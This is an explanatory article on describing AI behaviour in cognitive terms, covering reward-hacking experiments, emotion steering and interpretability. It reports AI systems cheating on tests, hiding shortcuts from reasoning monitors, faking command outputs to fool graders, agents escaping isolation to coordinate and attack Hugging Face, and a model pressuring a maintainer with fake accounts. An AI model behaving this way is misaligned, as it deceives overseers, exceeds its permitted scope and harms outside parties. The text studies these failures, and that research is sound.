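Suppose the odds of a bad character rather than a good one start at 1 to 1,000, and a bad character is 50 times as likely to cheat without permission. After one example of such cheating the odds are 1 to 20, and after two they are 5 to 2 in favour of the bad character. If the instructions allow a shortcut and both characters are equally likely to take it, the odds stay at 1 to 1,000. These numbers are invented, and a network doesn't calculate such odds explicitly. The same reasoning covers Betley and colleagues' lessons on insecure code, where the user's request made flawed code as natural for a harmless author as for a malicious one.

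Jose and Stastny repeated the main result with an open model, Llama-3.3-70B. They made the tests for 103 programming problems incorrect, so that an honest solution would fail. Over several training runs, models that learned to cheat without permission became more misaligned, while models that cheated with permission scored about the same as models that never learned to cheat. The permission was a short statement that the model's only goal was to pass the tests and that reward hacking counted as aligned behaviour in this case.

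However, Jose and Stastny report that Golechha and colleagues (2026) found no measurable benefit from permission in the models they tested. According to Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, longer training sometimes weakens the remedy, and it may be hard to predict which wording will work.

### A belief without the expected consequences

Jose and Stastny also tested whether a developer could give the model the relevant belief in advance, so that later training would not need a special prompt. They trained Llama on about 56,000 artificial documents that portrayed reward hacking as a helpful way to find flaws in tests. By the usual standards, the model came to believe this, since it expressed the view when asked, applied it in related situations, defended it in debates and approved of its own cheating.

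If the model had acquired the belief that the prompt expresses, that belief should have had the same protective effect. Instead, after learning to cheat, these models were more misaligned than models that had learned to cheat without the documents. Their training runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36, on a scale where higher is worse.

In another experiment, the documents linked cheating to particular ethical views that had no prior connection with it. Models trained on those documents adopted the views once they had learned to cheat. Jose and Stastny therefore suggest that training on documents can create a new association more easily than it can override an old one, such as the one between cheating and bad conduct.

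This is a useful test of a cognitive description because the model passed nearly every check that involved asking it about the belief. Calling it a "belief" also implied a prediction about later training, and that prediction failed. It may be better to say that the model had learned to express and apply a view of cheating, without assuming that the view would control what it learned next.

### Character or context?

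An alternative to the character explanation is that the model may learn to misbehave in situations that resemble its training, and researchers miss this when their test questions don't resemble that training. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, looked for such cases by adding cues from the training data to the test questions.

In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But when a user said they were bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned, compared with none when the user was bored on a road trip. The fish context mattered even though the misaligned answers were no longer recipes.

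Training on insecure code produced the same pattern on a larger scale. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code (20%) and ordinary helpful conversations. The model looked almost perfectly aligned on the standard questions, but 22.3% of its answers were misaligned when it was told to format them like code. For GPT-4.1, the figure was 31.2%.

These results may explain an odd finding in the persona study. Wang and colleagues saw the toxic persona direction become more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, although their test found no misalignment at that level. Dubiński and colleagues did find misaligned answers at 5% insecure code, but only when the question contained a cue. The activations may have reflected misalignment that the standard questions did not bring out, although nobody has shown this in a single model.

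Retraining on good examples also left some misalignment behind. After 10,000 helpful conversations, the version of GPT-4o trained on insecure code gave almost no misaligned answers to the plain questions, but 0.41% of its answers were misaligned when the coding instruction was included. The retraining largely worked, but a test without such cues would not have detected the remaining misalignment. Wang and colleagues used a test without such cues to show that about 120 examples were enough.

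The most serious difficulty for the character explanation is that an instruction forbidding some conduct can trigger it. If a model learns that the conduct is acceptable only when instructions allow it, forbidding it should prevent it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on a small set of answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, mixed with harmless data, under the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Most of the resulting models nearly always called themselves Hitler when given that instruction, and never or hardly ever did without it. Yet many also did so under the instruction "Never adopt any unexpected characters". They seem to have responded more to the form of the sentence than to its meaning.

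A similar problem appeared when a model was trained on insecure code with a prompt that called the assistant malicious. Harmless instructions such as "You are a truthful assistant" could then bring out misaligned answers. The problem was smaller when the model trained on its own answers, as in reinforcement learning. After GPT-4.1 trained on its own false answers to trivia questions, neither a harmless variant of the training prompt nor one with the opposite meaning produced misconduct. The exact prompt still produced it 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% when GPT-4.1 trained on another model's answers.

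The context explanation is therefore better than the character explanation at predicting when the misconduct appears, but weaker at predicting what kind appears. A prompt's resemblance to the poisonous fish recipes in the training data would explain more bad recipes, but not why a bored user on a fishing trip should get other kinds of harmful suggestions. Dubiński and colleagues combine the two ideas in "conditional personas", characters that a model adopts when it meets certain cues. For a developer, this means testing a repaired model with prompts that resemble the bad training data, including prompts that resemble the permission.

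### Desperation and cheating

Character is a lasting trait, but people also explain cheating by what someone feels at the time. A student who has failed three times and has ten minutes left is more likely to copy than one who is calm. Researchers at Anthropic tested a version of this idea on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, and recorded its activations as it processed them. For each emotion they then calculated a direction, here for "desperate":

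direction = average activation in "desperate" stories − average across all emotions

They also removed components that were prominent in emotionally neutral text. If the direction represents only a word, it should be active when the word or a synonym appears. If it does more, it should respond to situations that would make a person desperate, and changing it should change what the model does.

Researchers gave Claude programming tasks with requirements that no honest solution could meet, such as adding up a long list of numbers in an impossibly short time. Activity along the "desperate" direction rose after each failed attempt, was highest when the model considered a shortcut, and fell once the shortcut had passed the tests. Claude cheated more often when steered with "desperate" and less often when steered with "calm".

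Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary for general readers, uses these results to defend some anthropomorphic reasoning. It argues that calling the model "desperate" describes a measurable pattern with demonstrable effects, and that people who refuse such words may miss important behaviour. Neither text claims that the model feels anything.

McDermott's warning about wishful mnemonics still applies to the direction's name. The direction also raises the probability of words such as "urgent" and "bankrupt", so someone might call it "urgency" and make many of the same predictions. We would expect a desperate person's state to persist, but Sofroniew and colleagues found no persistent emotional state in the activations. The directions mostly represent the emotion relevant to the current text, which can be a character's during a story and then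 the assistant's again afterwards. We therefore can't infer that a model will remain "desperate" when it moves on to a new task.

The vocabulary does suggest remedies. Anthropic proposes strengthening the model's representation of calm, or training the model not to associate failed tests with desperation. But steering towards "calm" also made the model more sycophantic, meaning more ready to agree with users who were wrong. The everyday word would not lead us to expect this effect, so a developer who wanted a calmer model would have to check for it.

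A model's written reasoning may not reveal the emotion representations that influence its behaviour. When the researchers steered the model away from "calm", it cheated with obvious signs of agitation, including outbursts in capital letters. When they steered it towards "desperate", it sometimes cheated just as readily while its reasoning looked composed and methodical. Anthropic warns that training a model not to express emotions might leave the underlying representations intact and only teach the model to mask them.

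### Penalising what a model writes

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) contains a related result on cheating, in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Google wanted to estimate the effect of training directly on a model's written reasoning, so it analysed a small existing run in which such training in effect penalised open talk of shortcuts. The run did not contribute to any model that Google released.

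Over the course of training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features of its solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of the model's shortcuts that it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who measured the problem by how often the model discussed shortcuts would have wrongly concluded that the penalty was working.

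If the 26% rise reflects a real increase in shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end. Combined with the other percentages, this means that shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned fell only from about 89 to 80. The penalty removed much of the talk about hacking but had a smaller effect on how many shortcuts the model disclosed.

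In a comparable run where the penalty was computed without access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant throughout training. This makes it unlikely that models just stop discussing shortcuts as they get better at taking them.

A penalty on certain words makes the model less likely to use them, whether or not anything in the model represents an aim to deceive. The figures can therefore be explained without claiming that the model learned to hide its cheating, which would attribute a motive to it. To test for that motive, researchers could ask the model directly whether it had taken a shortcut, in a setting where the penalty had never applied. A model that had only lost the habit of using certain words might still admit it, whereas one with a general aim of concealment should deny it or find other ways to cover it up.

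A developer doesn't have to settle that question to see that the remedy failed, because the solutions themselves contained more signs of cheating.

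## What was at stake in the 2026 dispute over "rogue" agents?

The most widely discussed case of 2026 was a break-in involving hundreds of agents, which are language models connected to software that lets them run commands and use other programs. In an experiment on cheating, researchers can change one condition and see whether the cheating stops. This case was not an experiment, so people had to work out from records why the agents had joined in. They soon disagreed about how to describe what happened as well as about the facts.

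In July 2026 OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which a model must break into software through one specified weakness and retrieve a secret code. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, who spent six days at OpenAI investigating for the research groups METR and Redwood Research, report these figures in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI calls "highly persistent", and nearly all the rest on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing which model had carried it out. According to the developer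 Simon Willison, OpenAI acknowledged five days later that the agents were its own.

### "Civilizations" and their critics

At the end of August, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations*, described the events as the story of three secret societies that formed inside OpenAI over three months, the second of which attacked Hugging Face. In his account, the agents grow desperate over impossible tasks, become "giddy with excitement" when they find each other, and die for the group. He compares two agents that coordinated the others to Philip of Macedon and Alexander the Great.

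Patel defended this language in an addendum quoted in Gizmodo's *Podcaster’s Viral Post About the Hugging Face Hack Sparks Debate*. Patel wrote that if an alien species behaved this way, Patel would not hesitate to call it a civilization. Patel also saw no value in avoiding words like "intention" and "motivation" when behaviour is "impossible to make sense of" without them. The columnist Parmy Olson quotes the same sentence in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, but with "difficult" instead of "impossible". The difference matters because a single adequate description without such words would refute the "impossible" version but not the "difficult" one, which implies only that such a description would be long or awkward.

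In *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, Marcus (2026) reprints and endorses a text by the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who calls Patel's account "dangerously misleading". Seth argues that agents are software, so they don't feel, want or assume anything, and can't die because they were never alive. He says that describing them otherwise distracts people from OpenAI's lax safeguards, may mislead them about why the agents acted as they did, and encourages calls for AI rights.

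Some critics blamed poor security instead. Marcus quotes the investor Jared Kubin, who saw elementary mistakes, such as letting thousands of agents write to the same storage. Gizmodo quotes the economist Christian Catalini, who blamed a race between AI companies in which security slows everyone down. Catalini's explanation also relies on motives, but those of the people who run the companies.

Seth's own explanation is that agents simply follow their code, much as water runs downhill. This has the same weakness that Kelly found in calling a river "just gravity acting on water". It applies equally to the agents that joined the attack and to one that called it malicious and refused, so it can't explain why they acted differently. It is also misleading, since no programmer wrote an instruction to attack Hugging Face. To correct a mistaken account of the causes, Seth would have to identify something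 more specific, such as the training, the task or the agents' access to shared tools.

### Describing functions and naming people

About two weeks before the incident, the linguist Emily M. Bender and Nanna Inie published advice on avoiding such language. *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization* (Bender and Inie, 2026) recommends describing systems by what people build or use them to do, and attributing agency to those people. Bender and Inie would replace "goal" with "success condition", "hallucination" with "undesirable output" and "AI agent" with "probabilistic, unverified software manipulator".

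Their advice to attribute agency to people works well here. According to OpenAI's account, summarised in MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026), monitors that read the models' written reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in, but they were not running during the tests. Writing "OpenAI tested these systems without its monitors" instead of "the agents escaped" makes clear who could have acted differently.

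"Success condition" is a poorer substitute for "goal". OpenAI's condition was to submit the right code. Within hours the agents had found a way to compute the code for any task and could have passed by submitting it, but many spent days trying to make their solutions look legitimate. They had read the ExploitGym paper and expected a second check on how they had obtained the code, which OpenAI's version did not have. To explain those days of work, we need a term for what the agents were working towards as well as one for what OpenAI was measuring. That term need not be "want", but it would have to play much the same role in the explanation.

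Olson is concerned about responsibility. She argues that words like "conspiring" and "rogue" make it easy to forget that OpenAI had seen warning signs months earlier and, by its own admission, failed to act on them. She prefers OpenAI's less dramatic explanation in terms of reward hacking, extreme persistence and unauthorised communication. These terms don't suggest emotion, but "persistence" still implies that the agents kept trying to achieve something.

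Anika Collier Navaroli's Columbia Journalism Review column *AI Can't Really 'Go Rogue'* (2026) cites Associated Press advice that AI systems "do not think, feel, want, or understand". Journalists should instead explain what a system does, how well it works, who built it and whom it could affect. Navaroli compares the agents to a young relative who worked out how to get onto a hotel's Wi-Fi and was not "rogue" but merely good at spotting patterns and highly motivated. The comparison makes the incident less mysterious, but partly by appealing to motivation.

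A separate problem is that the word "rogue" implies that an agent broke a rule. Higgins (2026), in *There are no “rogue” AI agents*, objects that in several other incidents OpenAI's agents had done unexpected things that apparently weren't forbidden. The objection is weaker for the Hugging Face attack, where the instructions allowed agents to use only the specified weakness and many acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope. But "rogue" also suggests a sudden change in agents that normally behave well, whereas OpenAI researchers told Wijk and colleagues that these models had been improvising unauthorised message boards since at least May.

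Critics of the word "rogue" can still take the danger seriously. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) calls it an unhelpful anthropomorphism, but also reports researchers' growing concern and their calls for a slowdown. By the end of September, the word had also appeared in the title of a US Senate hearing on attacks by AI agents. In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026), METR's president told the senators that policymakers needed reliable information about what people had actually observed.

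### Who predicted the cooperation?

Goedecke (2026), in *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents*, accepts that two explanations fit the facts: the agents decided to work together, or they were algorithms whose training had conditioned them to act this way. Goedecke argues that the first is better because it makes the agents' cooperation, their hierarchy of planners and workers, and even their quarrels unsurprising, while anyone who thinks of them as ordinary programs needs a new explanation for each. This argument relies on Dennett's test, which is whether describing a system in terms of beliefs and goals gives better predictions than the alternatives. The fairest evidence for Goedecke's view would therefore be predictions made before the incident.

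Goedecke gives two examples. The first is a 2009 essay, *Bayesians vs. Barbarians*, which Goedecke says arguably predicted coordinated, self-sacrificing AI agents. But the essay is mainly about whether a society of highly rational people could organise itself to win a war, and it reasons from an ideal of rationality, not from any resemblance between AI and ordinary people. The second is a spring 2025 podcast in which sceptics mocked the idea that AI agents would work. Goedecke concedes that this example is partly unfair, since someone can underestimate what agents will be able to do without being wrong about how human-like they are.

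METR came closer in May 2026, when it published a report documenting 44 incidents in which agents had acted against their users' intentions, including escapes from test environments. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, recorded that month, summarises the report as concluding that models had the "means, the motive, and the opportunity" to start small unauthorised operations inside AI companies. This forecast referred to motives and came before the attack, but it was more about misconduct in general than about cooperation among hundreds of agents. The 44 incidents would also have justified expecting more of them without any reference to motives.

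OpenAI's own records were the most specific basis for predicting what the agents would do. If agents had set up message boards during training in May, one could reasonably expect them to do so again in July. One researcher told Wijk and colleagues that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in some cases, which could explain why they followed one another's requests. Both points can be made without deciding whether agents resemble people.

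Goedecke anticipates the reply that a program trained on human text would naturally act like a human, and says that anyone who makes it has joined the side that calls the agents human-like. If so, the two explanations no longer compete, and it becomes more useful to ask which human traits the agents share. The comparison with people has mixed results. Wijk and colleagues noticed no free-riding, in which an agent benefits from the others' work without contributing. They also searched about 1,300 transcripts for agents that considered alerting a human and found between three and six, but none of these agents went on to do it. Among 1,200 human strangers, we would expect some shirkers and probably an informer. The agents' uniformity makes more sense given that nearly all of them were copies of the same model working on similar tasks.

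Many of the agents that made "sacrifices", by running experiments that could ruin their own chances in order to gather information for the others, believed they had already spoiled those chances by seeing the secret code too early. One reasoned that its "own utility" was "maybe already near zero", which made the sacrifice rational. Another agent, which had proposed one such kind of experiment, cancelled its own attempt minutes before finishing because the risk of failing its task was too high. A human-like picture of the agents is compatible with both the generosity and the caution, but we could not have used it to predict which one a particular agent would show.

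### What reasons did the agents give?

Hugging Face thought the agents had attacked it to steal test solutions. Wijk and colleagues proposed that the main motive was instead to learn how OpenAI marked the tasks, so that the agents could fool the marking program. They had AI systems examine the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Each agent could have several reasons.

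| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the marking program, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

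When the AI systems had to choose one main reason for each agent, they chose the marking program for about 60 agents and solutions or other records for about 30. Wijk and colleagues consider these two reasons hard to tell apart, since an agent might want records of other attempts to learn about the marking. The table also weakens Patel's picture of a society acting for the common good, because only 21 agents gave helping the others as a reason for joining, although many did help in practice.

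The remedy depends on which motive the agents had. If they were after solutions, developers should guard the solutions better. If they were trying to get past a check that they wrongly believed existed, developers could explain how tasks are marked and remove those with no legitimate solution. ExploitGym's makers estimate that 30% to 40% of its tasks are impossible by the intended method. According to MINT Research, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), so either the estimate is too high or the models had passed some of the impossible tasks by other means.

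Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that some of this evidence is weak. They had no time to check the classifications in the table closely. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse transcripts that were often millions of tokens long, although copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. Sol made errors that went unnoticed for some time and often accepted an agent's point of view uncritically. The researchers could not rule out that Sol had deliberately misled them. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though they say that, apart from what they note in the text, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

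More basically, a model's written reasoning may not reveal what drives its behaviour, as Anthropic found when it steered Claude towards desperation and the reasoning stayed calm. Researchers could test the proposed motive by giving the research model the same tasks and telling it exactly how the marking works. If it then stopped investigating the marking program, that would support the explanation. But Wijk and colleagues could not run the model, because OpenAI had restricted access to it after the incident.

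### Do motives distract from safeguards?

Seth's claim that human-like language distracts from safeguards is partly a claim about its effect on readers. Patel did tell readers about OpenAI's failings, calling AI training "kinda sloppy" and suggesting that the company had been lazy about marking. None of the critics shows that these readers blamed OpenAI less than other people did. Fortune (2026) accepts that attention should stay on OpenAI's accountability, but defends human-like language because it helps people without technical knowledge understand the incident.

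Asking about an agent's motives can lead researchers to examine the company's decisions. In July METR proposed that investigators of serious incidents should ask which "motives" drove the misconduct and how training and deployment had produced them. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR also wanted investigators to establish which safeguards were active and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the causes.

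The August investigation covered only part of this. At OpenAI's request, Wijk and colleagues considered whether ExploitGym had contributed to the misconduct, and they concluded that impossible tasks had driven agents to look widely for ways to cheat. But their agreement with OpenAI excluded how well its safeguards worked, and they did not investigate how the behaviour had arisen in training. The most detailed public study of the agents' reasons therefore leaves out the subject that Seth wanted people to discuss. The agreement is enough to explain that omission, whatever vocabulary the investigators used.

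In July, during a security test run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's model Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an outside software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) reports that the institute improved its isolation and monitoring, and separately investigated why the model had acted this way. AISI says that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected, so it did not need to explain the model's behaviour before improving its safeguards.

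Safeguards and motives are also harder to separate when agents interfere with the safeguards. At least 96 of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues studied contained command outputs that agents had faked in small tests of a way to hide cheating from the marking program. The investigators had to rely on the same transcripts. Where they saw agents reasoning about such tampering, the agents aimed to fool the automated check, not people. If that was their only aim, telling agents how their work is marked might remove much of the incentive, but agents that aimed to deceive people would still have a reason to tamper. OpenAI can protect its records without knowing why agents tamper with them, but knowing why would help it decide what else to protect.

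### Feelings, predictions and blame

The dispute was hard to settle partly because both sides did not separate the questions of whether agents feel anything, whether attributing goals to them predicts what they do, and who should answer for the harm. Patel writes about agents' plans and their delight in the same way. Seth objects both to saying that agents "want" things and to saying that they "die", although these words have different uses.

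The transcripts contain outbursts such as "OH MY GOD!", but a model trained on human writing could produce them whether or not it felt anything. Seth is sure that agents are not conscious, while Goedecke thinks that nobody knows whether a conscious machine is possible. We don't have to decide who is right to predict what agents will do. As Goedecke points out, we can say that a chess program is trying to protect its king without implying that it feels anything. Even if describing agents by their goals predicted their behaviour perfectly, that would not show that they can suffer, so it would not establish a case for AI rights. Seth's worry about rights is therefore a good reason to write that an agent's run "ended" instead of that it "died", but a much weaker reason to stop saying that agents were trying to learn how OpenAI marked their work.

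These two questions also don't settle who is to blame. A dog can feel pain and want a stranger's sandwich, but its owner may still have to pay if it bites the stranger. Goedecke similarly argues that if overenthusiastic interns at OpenAI had hacked Hugging Face, we could explain what they wanted and still hold OpenAI responsible. The comparison is imperfect because an intern can also be sued or punished, while an agent has no money to pay for damage. If anything, that makes it more important to identify the people and companies responsible.

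Saying that agents have goals can even strengthen the case against a developer. A company that knows its agents keep looking for ways around obstacles has more reason to expect trouble if it gives them impossible tasks and leaves monitoring off.

Anyone who sued OpenAI over the attack might argue that the company could have foreseen it, citing the message boards from May and the warning signs that OpenAI admits it saw months earlier and failed to act on. They would not have to prove that the agents wanted or felt anything. If OpenAI won because nobody could have foreseen the attack, the agents would not become liable in its place, and their goals might still help predict what similar agents will do.

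## Can looking inside a model settle which description is right?

Wijk and colleagues had to infer the agents' motives from what the agents wrote, but a model's written reasoning can be a poor guide to what causes its behaviour. Researchers who can read and change a model's activations may hope to do better. Finding an internal state that functions as a belief or a goal would vindicate the cognitive description. If they find no such state, attributing beliefs and goals to the model may seem as pointless as attributing them to Dennett's lectern.

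### What would count as finding a belief?

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside models. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that it should look for propositional attitudes, which are stances such as believing or wanting towards a proposition such as "it is raining". Finding the concepts that are active in a model is not enough, because "kill" and "humans" could both be active in a plan to kill humans and in a rule against it. Finding the whole proposition is not enough either, because a model that represents the outbreak of a war may believe it has happened, want it to happen, or suppose it for the sake of argument.

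Chalmers's long-term aim is a "thought log", a running list of a system's attitudes. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, 80% confidence that moving the queen to f8 will win, and then the goal of making that move.

Chalmers draws two main principles from the many philosophical theories of what makes a state represent something. Under the information principle, the state should vary with the thing it represents. Under the use principle, the state should affect what the system does in a suitable way. Probes test for information and interventions test for use. Researchers applied both to a network trained on the board game Othello. A probe could read from the activations whether there was a black tile on square e4. When the researchers changed the activations so that the probe read "white", the network made moves that suited a white tile. By contrast, the count that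 Dai and Fan's probe found at the end of the prompt carried information, but the models did not use it there.

A belief should also have consequences beyond one kind of question. Chalmers describes work by Meng and colleagues, who edited a language model so that it gave Rome as the Eiffel Tower's location. The edited model then produced advice to fly to Rome to see the tower, which looks like the result of a changed belief, but it did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". Someone who believed the tower was in Rome could name the city given the tower, and the tower given the city, so the edit changed something narrower than a belief.

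Failing to find a suitable state inside a model would not prove that the model lacks beliefs. Chalmers points out that a system can have beliefs even if it was not designed around them, and on Dennett's view a belief is a pattern in what the whole system does, so no single component has to correspond to it. Looking inside may also not settle what a state is about. According to the most popular philosophical theories, that depends partly on the system's surroundings, so "water" would refer to a different substance on a planet where something else filled the oceans.

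Chalmers avoids the question of whether AI systems have minds by using a broader notion of attitudes that applies even to a thermostat, which represents one temperature and aims at another. He accepts that an algorithmic explanation will often predict better than an explanation in terms of attitudes, but argues that the explanation in terms of attitudes may reveal reasons and general patterns that we would miss in the algorithmic details.

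### Belief or mere acceptance?

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, reconstruct the usual method as a matching exercise. Researchers pick a candidate internal state and compare it with a list of features that define a belief, a desire or an intention. For belief, they take a list from Herrmann and Levinstein:

- accuracy: the state is generally true where we would expect the system to get things right;
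- coherence: it fits together with the system's other states;
- uniformity: it works across different subjects;
- use: it helps to produce the output.

Most of the evidence comes from probes trained to tell true sentences from false ones. Some early probes stopped working when the sentences contained a negation, so they had not found a general representation of truth. Later work did better, but one study found two directions in the model's activations: one that tracks truth in general and another that also depends on whether the sentence is negated. A probe may also detect a property that usually accompanies truth, such as being widely believed by experts.

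Friedman and Duede's main objection is that a state could pass these tests without being a belief. The philosopher Michael Bratman says that people *accept* a proposition when they treat it as good enough to act on, even if they don't believe it. For example, a lawyer may accept for the length of a trial that a client is innocent. Like beliefs, acceptances guide action, can cover many subjects and have to be coherent to some extent. But acceptances change with what is at stake, while beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same from one setting to another.

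This distinction could matter for the Hugging Face attack, where agents acted as though OpenAI would check how they had obtained their codes. If they believed this, good evidence that no such check existed should have removed their reason to look for the marking program. If they only accepted it as a precaution, a lower penalty for being caught might have had more effect than such evidence. A probe trained on a list of true and false sentences would be unlikely to distinguish between the two.

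This is a strong objection to testing a probe on a single collection of sentences, but it doesn't rule out a better experiment on the same internal state. Researchers could vary the evidence and the stakes separately and see which one the state changes with. Friedman and Duede say that designing suitable data would be a research task in itself, and they don't call for abandoning work on internals.

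Researchers sometimes agree on what happened inside a model but disagree about how to describe it. Williams examined whether models have intentions, using cases where a model plans the last word of a rhyme. Even when the model had apparently settled on "hat", the alternative "cat" still affected how it wrote the line. Williams took this as evidence against calling the state an intention, because intentions are supposed to involve commitment. Friedman and Duede reply that people with firm plans also keep a Plan B in mind and adjust their first plan to keep that option open. More measurements of the model would not resolve this disagreement, because it is about what human intentions are like.

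Friedman and Duede call their argument the ecological critique because it says that we can identify mental states only by observing a system in varied surroundings. They borrow from a 2017 article in which Krakauer and colleagues argued that neuroscience had concentrated too much on neural circuits. Nobody would discover flight by studying a single ostrich feather, but someone who has watched birds flap their wings can ask what feathers contribute. In another example, researchers studying fish that sense objects with an electric field had applied signals to the whole fish, which resemble communication from other fish. After watching the fish hunt, they tried the more localised signals that prey produce and discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

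In the fish example, researchers learned what to look for inside by observing behaviour, so the example supports combining the two approaches. Friedman and Duede would put behaviour first and test models across different prompts, tools and conversation lengths. They cite an experiment by Geng and colleagues in which reading and discussion changed both the opinions that models stated and the choices they made. This is useful to know whether or not the models believe anything. Friedman and Duede also suggest checking replies that read more like stories, but Sui and colleagues' results on confabulation support this only slightly. They acknowledge that behavioural tests are less reliable for models that act differently when they detect a test.

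### Swapping a state between two runs

To connect the levels, researchers need a rule for deciding when a simple account is true of a complicated network. Causal abstraction, which Geiger and colleagues applied to neural networks in 2021, is one such rule. The simple account is a small algorithm with named variables, and a mapping links each variable to part of the network's activations. The account holds if changing those activations changes the output as the algorithm predicts.

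Let N be the network, A the account, Z one of its variables, and h the activations that the mapping links to Z. For every pair of inputs b and s, the condition is

N(b, with h set to its value on s) = A(b, with Z set to its value on s)

If b and s are the same input, this just means the network and the account give the same answer when nobody intervenes. Researchers usually report the share of pairs of b and s for which the network and the account match.

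Suppose we think a model answers "How many apples are there?" by working out a count and then stating it. We run it on a list of seven apples and record the activations at the end of the prompt that we think hold the count. Then we run it on a list of ten apples and replace the corresponding activations with the recorded ones. If the account is right, the model should now answer 7.

An answer of 7 could also mean we copied the model's finished answer instead of its count. To tell the two possibilities apart, we can put the same activations into a run with ten apples and a different question.

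| Question about the ten apples | Normal answer | Swapped state holds the count | Swapped state holds the answer | Model ignores the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How many apples are there? | 10 | 7 | 7 | 10 |
| How many more would make a dozen? | 2 | 5 | 7 | 2 |

Dai and Fan swapped the running count in this way, and the results matched the prediction more often in some models than in others. An explanation of a failure also has to reproduce the failure. If a model says 8 when there are 10 apples, the explanation must include a step that turns 10 into 8. When the count is swapped to seven, the model should then give whatever answer it normally gives for seven apples.

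Šekrst and Geld's *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) uses a similar experiment as its standard for a good check. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They thought it first identified Texas and then answered Austin. When they replaced the Texas feature with one for California, Claude answered Sacramento. The features came from a simpler network built to imitate Claude, but the answer came from Claude itself, so their prediction could have failed.

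The condition does not depend on what we call Z. Researchers could call it a belief, an acceptance or, as McDermott suggested for computer procedures, G0034, without changing the result of any swap. To show that "belief" is the better name, they would have to include evidence and stakes in the account and intervene on those too.

### When too many explanations fit

Passing such a test is weaker evidence for an account if many other accounts would also pass. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux and colleagues used networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. They found that several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, that one circuit could have several interpretations, and that several algorithms could satisfy the causal test on one network.

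The logical function XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true, shows how rival accounts arise. We can compute it as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". Both methods always give the same answer, but their intermediate steps differ. Swapping a network's internal states between runs should therefore help to separate the two accounts, although the network may contain activations that match both sets of steps.

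In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), Sutter and colleagues proved, under fairly mild assumptions, that any network can be mapped to any algorithm if there is no limit on how complicated the mapping can be. They also obtained a perfect match for language models with random weights, even though these models could not do the task, which was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". A flexible mapping can do the computation itself. If the activations still contain the whole list of apples, for example, the mapping could count them, and we could wrongly conclude that the network counts.

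One reply is to restrict the mapping. Most researchers allow only linear mappings, which match a variable to one or a few directions in the activations. A linear mapping can compute much less by itself, so a match is better evidence about the network. But this assumes that networks store the relevant information along directions, and Sutter and colleagues conclude that causal abstraction is uninformative without some assumption of this kind.

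Researchers can also test the mapping on inputs they did not use to find it, such as longer lists or lists separated by commas. A mapping that had only memorised its examples would fail, but one that had itself learned to count might pass. To check for this, they can apply the same procedure to an untrained copy of the network. If it works equally well there, the success comes from the mapping rather than from anything the network learned in training.

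*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) uses a brain scan to explain the need for such controls. In 2009 researchers showed a dead salmon photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis, which made many comparisons without correcting for chance, found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions. According to Méloux and colleagues, probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can likewise produce plausible explanations of random networks. They recommend treating an explanation as a statistical estimate with a stated uncertainty, and testing it against specific alternatives. In the apples example, one alternative is that the state tracks the length of the prompt. Testing lists with the same number of items but different numbers of tokens would help to distinguish the two explanations.

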